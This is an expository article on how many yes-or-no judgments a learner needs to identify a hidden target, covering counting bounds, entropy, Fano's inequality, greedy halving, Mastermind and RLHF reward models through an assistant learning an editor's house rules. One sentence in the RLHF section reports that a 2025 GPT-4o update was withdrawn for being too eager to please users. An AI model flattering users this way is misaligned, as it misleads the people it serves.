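# How many yes or no judgments it takes to learn what someone wants, and what such judgments cannot reveal

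## The problem: a hidden intention and a judge who says only yes or no

Learning from yes or no judgments means finding out what a person wants when each reply only chooses between two options, such as yes or no, acceptable or not, or this one or that one. The problem arises because people can often recognise good work more easily than they can describe it. Companies now train AI systems such as ChatGPT partly on human judgments of this kind. Mathematicians have long studied similar problems, including the code-breaking game Mastermind and group testing, in which a laboratory pools blood samples and tests the whole pool for infection at once.

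The problem has five parts. The *target* is the intended behaviour the learner is trying to identify. The *candidate set* contains every behaviour the learner considers a possible target before asking anything. The learner may ask certain *questions*, or queries, and each gets one answer. The *judge* is the person who answers, or a program standing in for that person. A *stopping rule* determines when the learner stops asking and acts on what it has learned.

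### Twenty house rules

Suppose a magazine editor uses an AI assistant to prepare articles. The magazine has 20 possible house rules, such as spelling out numbers below ten, putting no comma before the last "and" in a list, and never opening with a question. A rule is on if the editor wants it followed and off if she does not care. The target is her complete list of settings, which she has never written down. Each of the 20 rules has two settings, so there are 2^20, or 1,048,576, possible lists. These lists make up the candidate set.

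The assistant can do three things to find it out:

- It can ask about a rule directly, and she answers yes or no.
- It can submit a draft for approval. She approves the draft unless it breaks at least one rule that is on.
- It can submit two drafts for comparison. She picks the draft that breaks fewer of the rules that are on, and picks at random if the two are level.

These questions differ in how much their answers reveal. Either answer to a direct question settles whether one rule is on. If the assistant submits a draft that breaks rules 3, 7 and 12 and the editor approves it, all three rules are off. If she rejects it, at least one of them is on, but the assistant does not know which. A comparison can reveal even less. Suppose draft A breaks only rule 3 and draft B breaks only rule 7. If she picks B, the assistant can rule out only one of the four possible combinations, rule 7 on and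 rule 3 off.

How many questions the assistant needs depends on what counts as success. Aldridge, Johnson and Scarlett (2026), in *Group Testing*, separate several easily confused standards, most of which apply to the editor. The assistant might have to be certain of her list, or only right with high probability. It might have to get all 20 settings right, or be allowed one or two mistakes, and following a rule she does not care about may be less serious than missing one she does. The number of questions also depends on how reliable the judge is. Aldridge and colleagues distinguish tests that are always correct from tests that err, and random errors from errors chosen by an adversary. The editor described so far makes no errors, which makes the assistant's task easier.

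We have also implicitly assumed that the candidate set contains the target. If an editor had a twenty-first rule that nobody thought to list, none of the 1,048,576 candidates would match the editor's full set of rules.

### Bits, entropy and prior probability

Before asking anything, the assistant gives each candidate list a probability, called its *prior probability*, which may be higher for some lists than for others. The simplest assumption is that each rule is on with probability one half, independently of the others, which makes every list equally likely.

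A *bit* is the information in the answer to a yes or no question whose two answers are equally likely. Under the simple prior, a direct question about one rule brings back exactly one bit. Less likely answers carry more information: an answer of probability p carries log₂(1/p) bits, so an answer with a chance of one in four carries 2 bits. *Entropy* is the average information in an uncertain outcome, with each possible answer weighted by its probability. For a question that gets a yes with probability p, the average comes to

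h(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p).

This function reaches its highest value, 1, when p is one half, and it falls to 0 as either answer becomes certain.

The draft for approval shows why the average matters. The editor approves a draft that breaks five rules only if all five are off, which has a probability of 1 in 32. Approval would give the assistant 5 bits, because it would settle all five rules. Rejection is far more likely but gives only about 0.05 of a bit, because it removes only one candidate in 32. The average, h(1/32), is about 0.20 of a bit. A draft that breaks all 20 rules would give almost no information on average, because the editor will almost surely reject it.

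Which form of question is better depends on what the learner already believes, so a different prior can reverse the ranking. Suppose the assistant knows that this editor is easygoing and that each rule has a one in ten chance of being on. A direct question now yields h(0.1), about 0.47 of a bit, because the assistant can usually guess the answer. A draft that breaks seven rules is approved with probability 0.9^7, about 0.48, so it yields almost a full bit.

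The entropy of an answer is an upper limit on what the answer reveals about the target. It reveals that much only when the target fully determines the answer. In the comparison where draft A breaks rule 3 and draft B breaks rule 7, each draft wins half the time under the simple prior, so the answer has an entropy of one bit. But in half of the cases the two rules have the same setting and the editor picks at random, so her pick contains one bit of pure chance. On average, the answer therefore reveals only half a bit about her house rules.

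### Fixing the questions beforehand or choosing them along the way

Questioning is *adaptive* when each question can depend on earlier answers, and *non-adaptive* when the learner fixes all the questions in advance. An adaptive assistant submits one draft at a time and uses each verdict to write the next. If the editor rejects a draft that breaks rules 1 to 4, the assistant can then submit one that breaks only rules 1 and 2. A non-adaptive assistant sends the editor all the drafts at once and works out her list of rules from the full set of verdicts.

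Adaptive questioning can never need more questions than non-adaptive questioning, since an adaptive learner can ignore the answers until the end. But using the answers to choose later questions means waiting for them. Aldridge and colleagues point out that a laboratory can run non-adaptive tests in parallel, which matters when each test takes hours. Many practical schemes fall in between and work in *rounds*, in which the learner sends a batch of questions, reads all the answers and then writes the next batch.

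### How human judgments reach AI systems

The best-known use of such judgments in AI is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Reinforcement learning adjusts a system by trial and error so that it earns more of some numerical reward. Nobody has a formula for the reward that a helpful or tactful answer deserves, so developers fit one to human judgments instead. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describe the usual procedure, which has three stages:

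1. Developers take a language model that has learned to continue text and train it further on examples of good responses.
2. They show people two or more responses to the same prompt and record which one each person prefers. To these comparisons they fit a *reward model*, a function that scores an AI system's outputs.
3. They adjust the language model so that it produces responses with higher scores. A penalty keeps it from drifting too far from the model that came out of the first stage.

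People judge the responses in the middle stage. Liu and colleagues explain that comparing two responses is often much easier than writing an ideal one. In the last stage, the reward model replaces the human judges and can score far more responses than any group of people could read.

Liu and colleagues take an example from PRISM, a dataset of feedback from 1,500 people in 75 countries on 21 language models. A person asked whether the model knew who the South African president is. One model gave only a name, Jacob Zuma. Another named Cyril Ramaphosa, added that political positions can change and suggested checking the latest sources. The person preferred the second answer, but that choice alone doesn't show whether the reason was the correct name, the fuller reply or the note of caution.

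To get from choices to scores, developers have to assume something about how scores produce choices. The standard assumption is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. If outputs A and B have scores r_A and r_B, then

P(the judge prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)).

The chance of preferring A rises with the difference between the scores. Suppose each draft's score is minus the number of rules it breaks, counting only the rules that are on. Draft A breaks one such rule and scores −1, while draft B breaks two and scores −2. The difference is 1, so the formula gives the editor a 1 / (1 + 0.368), or about 0.73, chance of picking A, the better draft. If the scores were equal, she would pick each draft half the time, and if they differed by 3, she would pick the better one about 95 times in 100. Unlike the editor above, she makes mistakes, mostly when the drafts' scores are close.

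Developers fit a reward model by using the formula in reverse, starting with the choices and looking for the scores that make those choices most probable. Nathan Lambert's online textbook, the RLHF Book, describes the common construction, in which developers add a small final layer to a language model to turn its internal representation of a prompt and response into a single score. Liu and colleagues give the size of that representation as 768 numbers for the smallest version of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, and 12,288 for GPT-3. The editor's 20 switches are a much smaller example, but a useful one because every quantity in it can be worked out exactly.

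The amount of data has grown too. The RLHF Book reports that OpenAI used 33,000 prompts to train the reward model for InstructGPT, the 2022 model that set the pattern for RLHF. The recipe for Tülu 3, an open model from 2024, used about a million preference pairs.

The distinction between adaptive and non-adaptive questioning has other names in RLHF. *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2025) defines *offline* RLHF as using only existing comparisons, while *online* RLHF can collect more adaptively during training. The leading companies still use human comparisons. Anthropic states in its June 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5 that it engages workers on data platforms for "preference selection", safety evaluation and adversarial testing.

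Approval ratings are a simpler signal. A chatbot user clicks thumbs-up or thumbs-down on one response, much as the editor approves or rejects one draft. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the company added a reward signal based on such clicks to an April 2025 update of GPT-4o. OpenAI withdrew the update within days because the model had become too eager to please. A company can collect many such ratings at almost no cost, but users, rather than the company, choose the questions through what they ask and which responses they rate.

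In mathematics and programming, a program can often do the judging. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026) cites DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model whose training used test cases from the programming site LeetCode to check its code. The reward is typically 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail, so no reward model is needed. But the reward reflects only what the program checks. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which the developers trained purely on rule-based rewards, tended to mix languages in its answers. To fix this in DeepSeek-R1, they added later training stages with written examples and preference data.

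Developers also combine these signals. For tasks with no single correct answer, some use rubrics, which *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) describes as lists of explicit criteria. A language model assesses the response on each criterion, and a formula merges the results into one reward. A rubric is like the editor's list of house rules, except that somebody has already written it down. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes training separate expert models for areas such as mathematics, coding and instruction following, each guided by reward models for that area's success criteria, and then merging the experts into one model.

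### Three questions

The same three questions arise whether the judge is an editor, a paid worker or a test program. How many judgments does the learner need before it can stop? How many fewer does it need if it is adaptive, meaning that it can choose each question after seeing the earlier answers? And what stays unknown however many questions it asks?

The last of these depends little on how many questions the assistant can ask. A feature of the target is *identifiable* if the answers to all permitted questions would determine it. Suppose the assistant may only submit drafts, and its software automatically spells out every number below ten. No draft can then break a rule that such numbers must be spelled out, so the editor's verdicts are the same whether or not that rule is part of the target, and submitting more drafts would not help the assistant find out.

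## Counting the bits in the target and the fewest answers that could suffice

The editor's possible targets are easy to count because each of her rules is either on or off, which gives 1,048,576 possible lists. Most targets have no such obvious total. The learner first has to decide which behaviours to treat as possible and how far its final answer can be from the target and still be good enough. It can then count how many candidates a shortlist needs for every possible target to be close enough to one of them.

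Kulkarni, Mitter and Tsitsiklis (1990) solved this problem in *Active Learning Using Arbitrary Binary Valued Queries* for a learner that may ask any yes or no question. Let N(e), the *covering number*, be the size of the smallest list of candidates that includes one within e of every possible target. A learner that must always get within e of the target needs exactly log₂ N(e) questions, rounded up. That many are enough because the learner can keep cutting the list in half. With fewer questions, it has fewer than N(e) possible final answers, so some possible target is more than e from all of them.

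Suppose the editor will tolerate one wrong setting. Any list the assistant settles on is then good enough for 21 possible targets, the list itself and the 20 lists that differ from it in one setting. A shortlist that covers every target must therefore have at least 1,048,576 / 21, or about 50,000, lists, and choosing from it takes at least 16 questions. Sixteen are enough, because a shortlist of 65,536 can be built from the Hamming code, a classic error-correcting code. But the questions would ask whether her list belongs to some enormous collection of lists, and no editor could answer that. With direct questions, the same tolerance saves only one question, because the assistant asks about 19 rules and guesses the last.

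The learner also has to know how its errors will be measured. Kulkarni and colleagues measure the distance between two classifications by how often they disagree on a randomly drawn case, so a learner that doesn't know which cases will be common can't draw up a shortlist. They also proved that no fixed number of yes or no answers is then enough unless the candidate set is finite. Learning from random examples can still work for some infinite candidate sets, because the examples come from the same source as the cases used to measure the learner's errors.

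### A reward with continuous weights

An editor may care about some rules more than others. We can give each rule a weight from −1 to 1, where 1 means she hates to see it broken, 0 means she doesn't care, and −1 means she would rather see it broken. Learning a weight to unlimited decimal places would take infinitely many bits. *Reinforcement Learning, Bit by Bit* (Lu, Van Roy and colleagues, 2021) addresses the same problem in systems that learn by trial and error. It recommends choosing a coarser *learning target*, which should take a modest number of bits to learn and still let the system act nearly as well as possible.

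Here the coarser target is each weight to within an error of e. The range from −1 to 1 divides into 1/e intervals of length 2e, and the midpoint of each interval is within e of everything in it. One weight therefore has 1/e candidates and holds log₂(1/e) bits. With d weights there are (1/e)^d combinations, which hold

log₂ (1/e)^d = d log₂(1/e) bits.

For 20 weights and an error of 0.1, there are 10^20 candidates, or 66.4 bits, so the assistant needs at least 67 answers. Halving the permitted error adds only one bit per weight, so extra precision requires fairly few additional answers. Reducing the error to 0.01 raises the total to 133 bits, as would doubling the number of weights while keeping the error at 0.1.

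The choice of distance measure changes the number of bits only modestly. Lecture notes from Carnegie Mellon University (2016) show that for a ball of radius 1 in d dimensions, the logarithm of the covering number at error e lies between d log(1/e) and d log(1 + 2/e), whichever standard measure of length defines both the ball and the distances. For 20 weights and an error of 0.1, the range is 66 to 88 bits.

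The same formula gives a rough estimate of the bits needed to specify a reward model. If the final layer has one weight for each number in the language model's representation, an error of 0.01 requires about 5,100 bits for the smallest GPT-2, which has 768 numbers, and about 82,000 for GPT-3, which has 12,288. These totals may be too high, since many different weights would rank the same responses in the same order, or too low, since developers often adjust the rest of the network as well.

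The number of bits depends on how many distinctions there are, not on how much they matter. Lu and colleagues quote a 1966 remark by the decision theorist Ronald Howard that losing everything in the stock market and eating whale steak for supper carry the same information if they are equally likely. It can therefore make sense to set different tolerances for different weights. If ten of the editor's rules hardly ever come up, an error of 0.5 might be acceptable for their weights, which would then need only one bit each. The total would fall from 66 bits to 43.

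### The counting bound

Suppose there are M candidates, the learner asks n yes or no questions and every answer is correct. The fewest answers that could suffice follow in three steps:

1. Each answer is yes or no, so there are at most 2^n possible records of answers.
2. The learner bases its final answer on the record, so two candidates with the same record lead to the same final answer.
3. To be right whichever candidate is the target, the learner needs a different record for each. So 2^n must be at least M, and n must be at least log₂ M.

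This is the *counting bound*. Aldridge and colleagues point out that it holds for both adaptive and non-adaptive questioning. An adaptive learner chooses each question based on the earlier answers, so the record of answers determines everything it does. For the editor's 2^20 lists, the bound is 20 answers.

If each answer has r possible values, n answers can produce r^n different records, so n must be at least log₂ M / log₂ r. A mark from one to five carries up to 2.3 bits, so an editor who gave such marks could in principle convey her whole list in nine answers.

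Baldassini, Johnson and Aldridge (2013), in *The Capacity of Adaptive Group Testing*, proved that a learner that stops short of the bound, after n answers, has at most a 2^n / M chance of picking the right one of M equally likely candidates. There are 2^n possible records of answers, and the learner can name only one candidate for each, so it can be right about at most 2^n candidates. After 19 answers the assistant has at best an even chance of naming the editor's list, and after ten its chance is at most 1 in 1,024.

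Accepting some risk of failure saves few, if any, questions. A learner that has to be right only half the time saves one. In the editor's case, a learner that has to be right nine times in ten saves none, because it still has to distinguish more than 900,000 lists.

### Unequal priors

When some candidates are more likely than others, the learner can arrange its questions so that it identifies the likely ones sooner. The entropy H of the prior then replaces log₂ M. *Twenty (simple) questions* (Dagan, Filmus and colleagues, 2016) gives the standard result that every strategy needs at least H questions on average and the best one needs fewer than H + 1.

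Suppose the magazine takes all its rules from one of four published style guides, A, B, C and D, with probabilities 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8. The assistant asks whether the guide is A, then B, then C, stopping at the first yes. It needs one question if the guide is A, two if it is B and three otherwise, for an average of 1.75. The entropy is also 1.75 bits, so no strategy has a lower average. If the four guides were equally likely, the lowest possible average would be 2.

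Huffman's algorithm finds the best strategy for any prior by working backwards. It joins the two least likely candidates into a group, treats the group as a single candidate with the combined probability of the two, and repeats until everything is in one group. The learner then undoes the joins, starting with the last, and asks each time which of the two parts contains the target.

For the easygoing editor, whose rules are each on with probability 0.1, the entropy is 20 × 0.47, or about 9.4 bits. The best strategy so needs fewer than 10.4 questions on average, about half as many as asking about every rule. An unusual editor, however, can face many more questions than average. Shannon-Fano coding, another method that averages at most H + 1 questions, assigns log₂(1/p) questions, rounded up, to a candidate of probability p. Under this method, an editor with every rule off faces four questions,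 while one with every rule on faces 67.

### Fano's inequality

The counting bound treats every answer as if it could carry a full bit. Many carry less, and *Fano's inequality* takes this into account. Scarlett and Cevher (2019), in *An Introductory Guide to Fano's Inequality with Applications in Statistical Estimation*, state it for M equally likely candidates. If the answers reveal I bits about the target on average, then

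P(error) ≥ 1 − (I + 1) / log₂ M.

For the learner to be wrong only rarely, the answers must remove nearly all of the original uncertainty, log₂ M bits. Suppose someone sees the learner's guess and wants to find the target. She first asks whether the guess is right, which gives her at most one bit. If it is wrong, she needs at most another log₂ M bits. So the uncertainty left after the guess is at most 1 + P(error) × log₂ M. It is also at least log₂ M − I, because the guess can't contain more information about the target than the answers did, which is I bits. Combining these bounds gives the inequality.

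The counting bound is stronger than Fano's inequality when every answer is correct and the candidates are equally likely. After nine answers about the editor's rules, Fano's inequality guarantees only that the assistant is wrong at least half the time, while the counting bound guarantees that it is wrong at least 2,047 times in 2,048. Fano's inequality is useful when answers are partly random, whether because of ties or a judge's mistakes.

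In the editor example, the editor's choice between two drafts that each break one rule reveals only half a bit. Scarlett and Cevher show that, when the questions are fixed in advance and chance affects each answer independently, the answers together reveal at most the sum of what each reveals separately. Twenty such comparisons therefore reveal at most 10 bits, so the assistant gets her list wrong at least 45% of the time. To reduce that to 10%, it needs at least 17 bits, or 34 comparisons.

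The inequality can also allow for error by dividing M by the largest number of candidates that one guess can be close enough to. Scarlett and Cevher describe this as dividing the candidates into regions and asking the learner only for the right region. If the editor accepts one wrong setting, log₂ M falls from 20 to log₂(1,048,576 / 21), or 15.6. For continuous targets, *Distance-based and continuum Fano inequalities with applications to statistical estimation* (2013) replaces the numbers of candidates with volumes. With 20 weights and an error of 0.1, the whole range has 10^20 times the volume of the region around one guess, the same figure as before.

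Tolerating some errors does not always greatly reduce the number of answers needed. In large group-testing problems with few infected samples, allowing the laboratory to miss a tenth of those lowers Scarlett and Cevher's bound on the number of tests by only about a tenth.

### Why the bound is often out of reach

To reach the counting bound, each question must split the remaining candidates about evenly. Each of the editor's direct questions cuts the number of remaining lists exactly in half, so 20 are enough.

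Now suppose that the assistant may only propose a complete list and ask, "Is it exactly this setting?" The first proposal has a 1 in 1,048,576 chance of being right. A yes would carry 20 bits but is very unlikely, and a no carries about 0.0000014 of a bit, so the first answer provides about 0.00002 of a bit on average. After half a million noes, about half of the lists are still possible, so the assistant has gained only about one bit. It needs 1,048,575 questions in the worst case and about half that many on average. The target still holds 20 bits and the editor still answers yes or no, so the assistant needs more questions only because of the limit on what it may ask.

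Lecture notes from the University of Washington make the same contrast with two candidate sets. In one, each candidate is a cut-off on an ordered scale, and a learner can find the right one by repeatedly testing the middle of the remaining range. In the other, each candidate picks out a single item, and no method is better than checking them one by one.

A learner can do well even if it can choose from only a small set of questions. With n candidates, it could ask about any of 2^n groups, and Dagan and colleagues note that Huffman's algorithm may call for any of them. But if the candidates have a natural order, about 2n simple questions are enough: "does it come before c?" and "is it c?" for each candidate c. Their method asks about the most likely candidate if its probability is above 0.3. Otherwise it splits the order where the total probabilities on the two sides are closest to equal.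 It needs at most H + 1 questions on average, whatever the prior. Matching the best strategy exactly for every prior requires a much larger set of questions. Dagan and colleagues showed that roughly 1.25^n are enough, and that for infinitely many values of n, no substantially smaller set would do. Filmus and Mehalel (2021), in *Optimal sets of questions for Twenty Questions*, later worked out the approximate minimum for every n.

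A judge can also make a poor question more useful by adding information to a no. *Learning from Equivalence Queries, Revisited* (Braverman, Livni and colleagues, 2026) studies a learner that proposes a complete answer and, if it is wrong, receives a case on which it fails. In the paper's simplest example, exactly one of n items is correct. If the judge always points to the wrongly proposed item, the learner may need n − 1 proposals. But a wrong proposal and the target disagree on only two items, the proposed one and the correct one, so a judge who picks between them at random reveals the target half the time. The expected number of proposals therefore stays small however large n is.

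They also consider a judge who points to a failure without giving the right answer, as users do when they flag a chatbot's response. With two possible labels, the missing answer makes no difference, because the right label must be the other one. With k possible labels, it can multiply the number of proposals by roughly k log k.

The editor could help in the same way by naming one wrong setting each time she refuses a list. The assistant would correct that setting and try again. Starting from a random list, it would need 11 proposals on average and never more than 21. But her reply would then be one of 21 possible values rather than a yes or no.

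### What a good prior saves and a wrong one costs

If the assistant knows that at most three of the 20 rules are on, only 1,351 lists remain possible, and the counting bound falls from 20 answers to 11. A language model's earlier training on text can provide this kind of prior knowledge.

Such knowledge can also reduce the losses from mistakes made while learning. *On Bits and Bandits* (Shufaro, Merlis and colleagues, 2024) analyses a learner that repeatedly chooses among K options and loses something whenever it doesn't choose the best one. Its total loss grows with the square root of the number of bits it has to learn. With 16 options, finding the best takes up to four bits. A hint that narrows the options to two leaves one bit to learn, so the total loss roughly halves.

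An assistant with a badly wrong prior can still find the target, but it needs more questions. Dagan and colleagues show that the average number of questions is the entropy of the true distribution plus a penalty for the mismatch, the Kullback-Leibler divergence. Suppose the assistant plans its questions for the easygoing editor but meets one whose rules are each on with probability one half. It now needs about 35 questions on average, although 20 direct questions would have been enough.

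Giving the target a probability of zero is far worse, because no sequence of answers then leads the strategy to the target. Suppose the magazine uses a fifth style guide, E. The assistant asks about A, B and C, and the editor truthfully answers no each time, so the assistant concludes that the guide is D. None of her answers contradicted its assumptions, so it has no reason to suspect a mistake.

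The learner can guard against this if it can describe a wider candidate set. The assistant that expects at most three rules to be on can first ask whether that is so. If the editor says yes, it needs 11 more answers, and if she says no, it can ask about all 20 rules. This check adds only one question, but it cannot reveal a twenty-first rule that nobody has thought of.

### The number of answers and the work of using them

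The counting bound gives the fewest answers that could suffice, but working out the target from those answers may take a great deal of computation. A computer can easily check a million lists against the editor's replies. For the 20 weights, 67 answers might be enough, but there are 10^20 candidates, and a machine that checked a billion a second would need about 3,000 years to check them all. If the editor can answer questions about one weight at a time, the assistant can find each weight by repeated halving. That takes four questions per weight, or 80 in all, which is 13 more than the bound but avoids the search.

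Such a shortcut isn't always available. Scarlett and Cevher report that in some settings of group testing with unreliable tests, a learner can match the lower bound by finding the set of infected samples that best explains all the results. In 2019, doing this efficiently was still an open problem.

Communication engineers also knew a theoretical limit before they could reach it. Lu and colleagues recount that Claude Shannon's work in the 1940s established how much information a channel could carry, but algorithms to reach those limits came only in the 1960s, and practical versions in the 1990s. They argue that reinforcement learning researchers instead developed methods first and gave little attention to how much data those methods needed.

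## Choosing each question in the light of earlier answers

Repeated halving, which finds the editor's 20 weights in 80 answers, is a simple case of a general procedure called *greedy halving*. The learner keeps a list of the candidates that fit every answer so far. It asks whichever available question splits these candidates most evenly, then removes those that the answer contradicts. It repeats this until one candidate remains, or until the remaining candidates are close enough to one another. If some candidates are more likely than others, the learner splits their total probability evenly rather than their number. The procedure is greedy because the learner picks the best next question without planning the ones after it.

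For the easygoing editor, who has few rules on, the assistant starts with a draft that breaks seven rules, because she is about equally likely to approve or reject it. If she approves it, all seven rules are off and the assistant can try another seven. If she rejects it, the assistant can next submit a draft that breaks only three of the seven, because that draft has about a 48% chance of approval.

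### Finding a cut-off

Halving saves the most when the candidates are ordered. Suppose the editor objects to sentences over a certain length but can't say what length. The assistant takes 1,000 sentences from back issues and sorts them from shortest to longest. She would approve every sentence up to some point and reject every one after it, so there are 1,001 possible cut-offs. The assistant shows her the middle sentence, then the middle of whichever half still contains the cut-off, and repeats this until only one cut-off is left. Ten verdicts are enough to find it, and the cut-off determines her verdicts on the other 990 sentences.

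If she judged sentences picked at random instead, the assistant would know only that the cut-off lies between the longest sentence she approved and the shortest she rejected. To misjudge at most a fraction e of future sentences, it would need about 1/e random verdicts, whereas halving needs about log₂(1/e). For an error of 0.001, that is roughly 1,000 random verdicts, or 10 with halving. Each time the allowed error is cut in half, the random method needs twice as many verdicts and halving needs one more.

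This is the standard example of *active learning*, in which a learner has many unlabelled cases and chooses which ones a person should label. *Analysis of a greedy active learning strategy* (Dasgupta, 2004) explains that such learners usually choose from real cases because a learner that makes up its own can produce examples so unnatural that they bewilder people.

### What greedy halving guarantees

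Greedy halving isn't always the best strategy. The candidates may fall into several groups, and the learner could search the right group quickly if it knew which one that was. But a question that identifies the right group may split the candidates less evenly than some other question, so the greedy learner asks the other one instead.

Dasgupta proved a limit on how much this can cost. If the best strategy needs Q questions on average, greedy halving needs at most

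4 Q ln(1/p),

where p is the probability of the least likely candidate. The proof rests on the fact that if Q questions are enough on average, at least one available question must remove about 1/Q of the total probability. The greedy learner picks a question at least that good. If it keeps removing about 1/Q of what remains, the remaining probability falls to p after about Q ln(1/p) questions. The factor of 4 allows for complications, such as a single candidate that holds most of the probability.

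The guarantee is loose. For the editor's 1,048,576 equally likely lists, it ensures only that greedy halving needs at most 55 times as many questions as the best strategy, although with direct questions both need exactly 20. In *A Tight Analysis of Greedy Yields Subexponential Time Approximation*, Li, Liang and Mussmann (2019) improved the factor for M equally likely candidates to 6 log M / log Q, where Q is the number of questions the best strategy needs. That is about 28 here. For a given number of candidates, the factor shrinks as Q grows. If the best strategy needed 1,024 questions to separate a million candidates, greedy halving would need at most 12 times as many. They also showed that no better guarantee is possible for greedy halving, apart from the constant.

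Greedy halving can do much worse when the candidates have unequal probabilities. Dasgupta's paper describes a family of such problems. In one with 201 candidates, the best strategy averages fewer than three questions, while greedy halving averages at least 50. A cleverer method may not help, because Li and colleagues report that guaranteeing a substantially better factor than log M for every such problem is NP-hard. An efficient way to do so would also efficiently solve thousands of other problems for which no efficient method is known.

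These guarantees assume that every answer is correct and that the target is among the candidates. A single wrong answer permanently removes the target from the candidates. The guarantees also cover only the average number of questions over the prior, and they compare greedy halving only with strategies that use the same set of questions. If none of those questions splits the candidates well, even the best strategy needs many questions.

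### When no question splits the candidates

Dasgupta's *Coarse sample complexity bounds for active learning* gives simple examples in which choosing each question based on earlier answers hardly helps. One concerns ranges on a line. Suppose the editor wants a summary box on articles whose length falls within a certain range, and she can say only whether a given article should have one. Suppose also that the possible lengths are divided into 100 non-overlapping ranges, each containing 1% of the magazine's articles. She might want boxes for any one of these ranges, or she might never want a box.

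When she says no to an article, the assistant can rule out only one range, so it needs up to 100 questions, and about 50 on average if the target is one of the 100 ranges. In general it needs about 1/e questions to get its error below e, roughly as many as with random articles. If she never wants a box, the assistant's first guess may well be right, but it still needs 100 "no" answers to be sure.

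A wide range is much easier to find. If it covers 30% of articles, the assistant will find one that needs a box after three or four random questions. It can then find each end of the range by halving. So even within one simple candidate set, the number of questions can vary from about log(1/e) to about 1/e, depending on the target. Dasgupta found the same spread when a straight line divides points on a circle into two classes, because the line may cut off a large arc or a tiny one.

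He also defined a quantity, the *splitting index*, that predicts which case a learner is in. For every pair of candidates that disagree on more than a fraction e of cases, the learner must eliminate at least one member. A question has a splitting index of ρ if either answer would break up at least a fraction ρ of these pairs in this way. If questions this good are available, a learner can succeed with about d/ρ answers, ignoring logarithmic factors, where d measures how complex the candidate set is. If they aren't, the learner needs at least 1/ρ answers. The value of ρ is one half for the sentence cut-off and falls to about e for very narrow ranges.

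Useful questions may also be rare. In another of Dasgupta's examples, only a small fraction τ of cases would let the learner start halving the remaining possibilities at once, so it has to look through about 1/τ unlabelled cases to find one. This search can take a lot of computation, but it takes none of the judge's time.

Sometimes adapting the questions to earlier answers doesn't help even on average. Suppose a magazine has 1,000 possible rules and the assistant knows that exactly three are on. Identifying those three takes only 27.3 bits of information, but if the assistant can ask about only one rule at a time, it needs about 750 questions on average to find them all, whatever order it asks in. Dasgupta proved that for any problem of this form with m rules, at least two of them on and no more than half, every strategy needs at least m/8 questions on average. Testing many rules at once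 does help, because a draft that breaks about 200 of them has roughly an even chance of approval.

### Mastermind with four pegs

In Mastermind each answer can give more information than a yes or no. One player, the codemaker, hides a row of four coloured pegs. The pegs come in six colours and repeats are allowed, so there are 6^4, or 1,296, possible codes. The other player, the codebreaker, guesses a row. The codemaker replies with a black peg for each position that is right and a white peg for each further peg with a correct colour in the wrong place. There are 15 ways for the black and white pegs to add up to four or fewer, but three black and one white is impossible, which leaves 14 replies.

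Two replies can produce at most 14 × 14, or 196, records. The codebreaker therefore needs at least three replies to know the code, and at least four guesses to win. Knuth (1976) gave a strategy in *The Computer as Master Mind* that always wins within five guesses. Doerr, Doerr and colleagues (2012) report in *Playing Mastermind with Many Colors* that he also showed that no strategy can guarantee a win in four.

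With 14 possible replies, "the most even split" can be defined in several ways. Knuth chose the guess whose worst reply leaves the fewest codes. Li and colleagues mention two alternatives, the guess that separates the most pairs of candidates and the guess that gains the most information on average. With only two possible answers, all three rules lead to the same question.

Knuth's strategy starts with 1122, where each digit stands for a colour. One of his games runs as follows.

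| Guess | Reply | Codes left |
|---|---|---|
| 1122 | 1 black | 256 |
| 1344 | 1 white | 44 |
| 3526 | 1 black, 2 white | 7 |
| 1462 | 1 black, 1 white | 1 |
| 3632 | 4 black | |

The fourth guess, 1462, can't be the code, because 1122 would then have scored two blacks. Knuth chose it because each of the seven remaining codes would give a different reply. Guessing any of those seven would not separate them all. If the codebreaker guessed 4625, for example, a reply of one black and one white would leave both 3632 and 3662 possible, and the codebreaker might need a sixth guess.

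The most informative guess can be one that the learner already knows is wrong. An assistant choosing which draft to submit may likewise learn more from the verdict on a worse draft than from the verdict on its best one. A wrong guess in Mastermind uses up only a turn, but an editor has to read the worse draft.

Like greedy halving, Knuth's rule performs much better than its proven guarantee. Berger, Chute and Stone (2016) proved that the rule needs at most nk guesses for n positions and k colours, or 24 in the original game.

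### Counting matches and weighing coins

Suppose the assistant shows the editor a list of settings and she reports how many match her own. This is Mastermind with 20 positions, two colours (on and off) and black pegs only. There are 21 possible replies, from 0 to 20, so each carries up to 4.39 bits and the counting bound is five answers.

Five replies can't be enough if every list is complete. Changing one setting in a list changes the number of matches by exactly one, so the first reply determines whether each later reply will be odd or even. Later replies therefore have at most 11 possible values. Five replies can produce at most 21 × 11^4, or 307,461, different records, which is too few to distinguish 1,048,576 lists. The assistant can avoid this restriction by leaving some rules out of a list and asking how many of the settings shown are right.

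The same problem appeared as a puzzle about coins in 1960. Martinsson (2023), in *Optimal schemes for combinatorial query problems with integer feedback*, recounts that Shapiro and Fine asked how many weighings it takes to find the counterfeits among n coins when a genuine coin weighs 10 grams and a counterfeit 9. Weighing a group of coins on an accurate scale shows how many are counterfeit. The coins correspond to the editor's possible rules, and the counterfeits to the rules that are on.

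Two answers are enough for three rules:

1. The assistant proposes that rules 1, 2 and 3 are all on. The number of matches is the number of these rules that are on.
2. It proposes that rule 1 is on and rule 2 is off, and leaves out rule 3. The number of matches, minus one, is rule 1 minus rule 2, counting a rule as 1 if it is on and 0 if it is off.
3. It adds the two results. The total is twice rule 1 plus rule 3, so it is odd exactly when rule 3 is on. Rules 1 and 2 then follow.

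Suppose rules 1 and 3 are on and rule 2 is off. The editor's replies are 2 and 2, so the results are 2 and 1, which add up to 3. Because 3 is odd, rule 3 is on. Subtracting 1 from 3 and halving gives 1, so rule 1 is on, and the first reply then shows that rule 2 is off.

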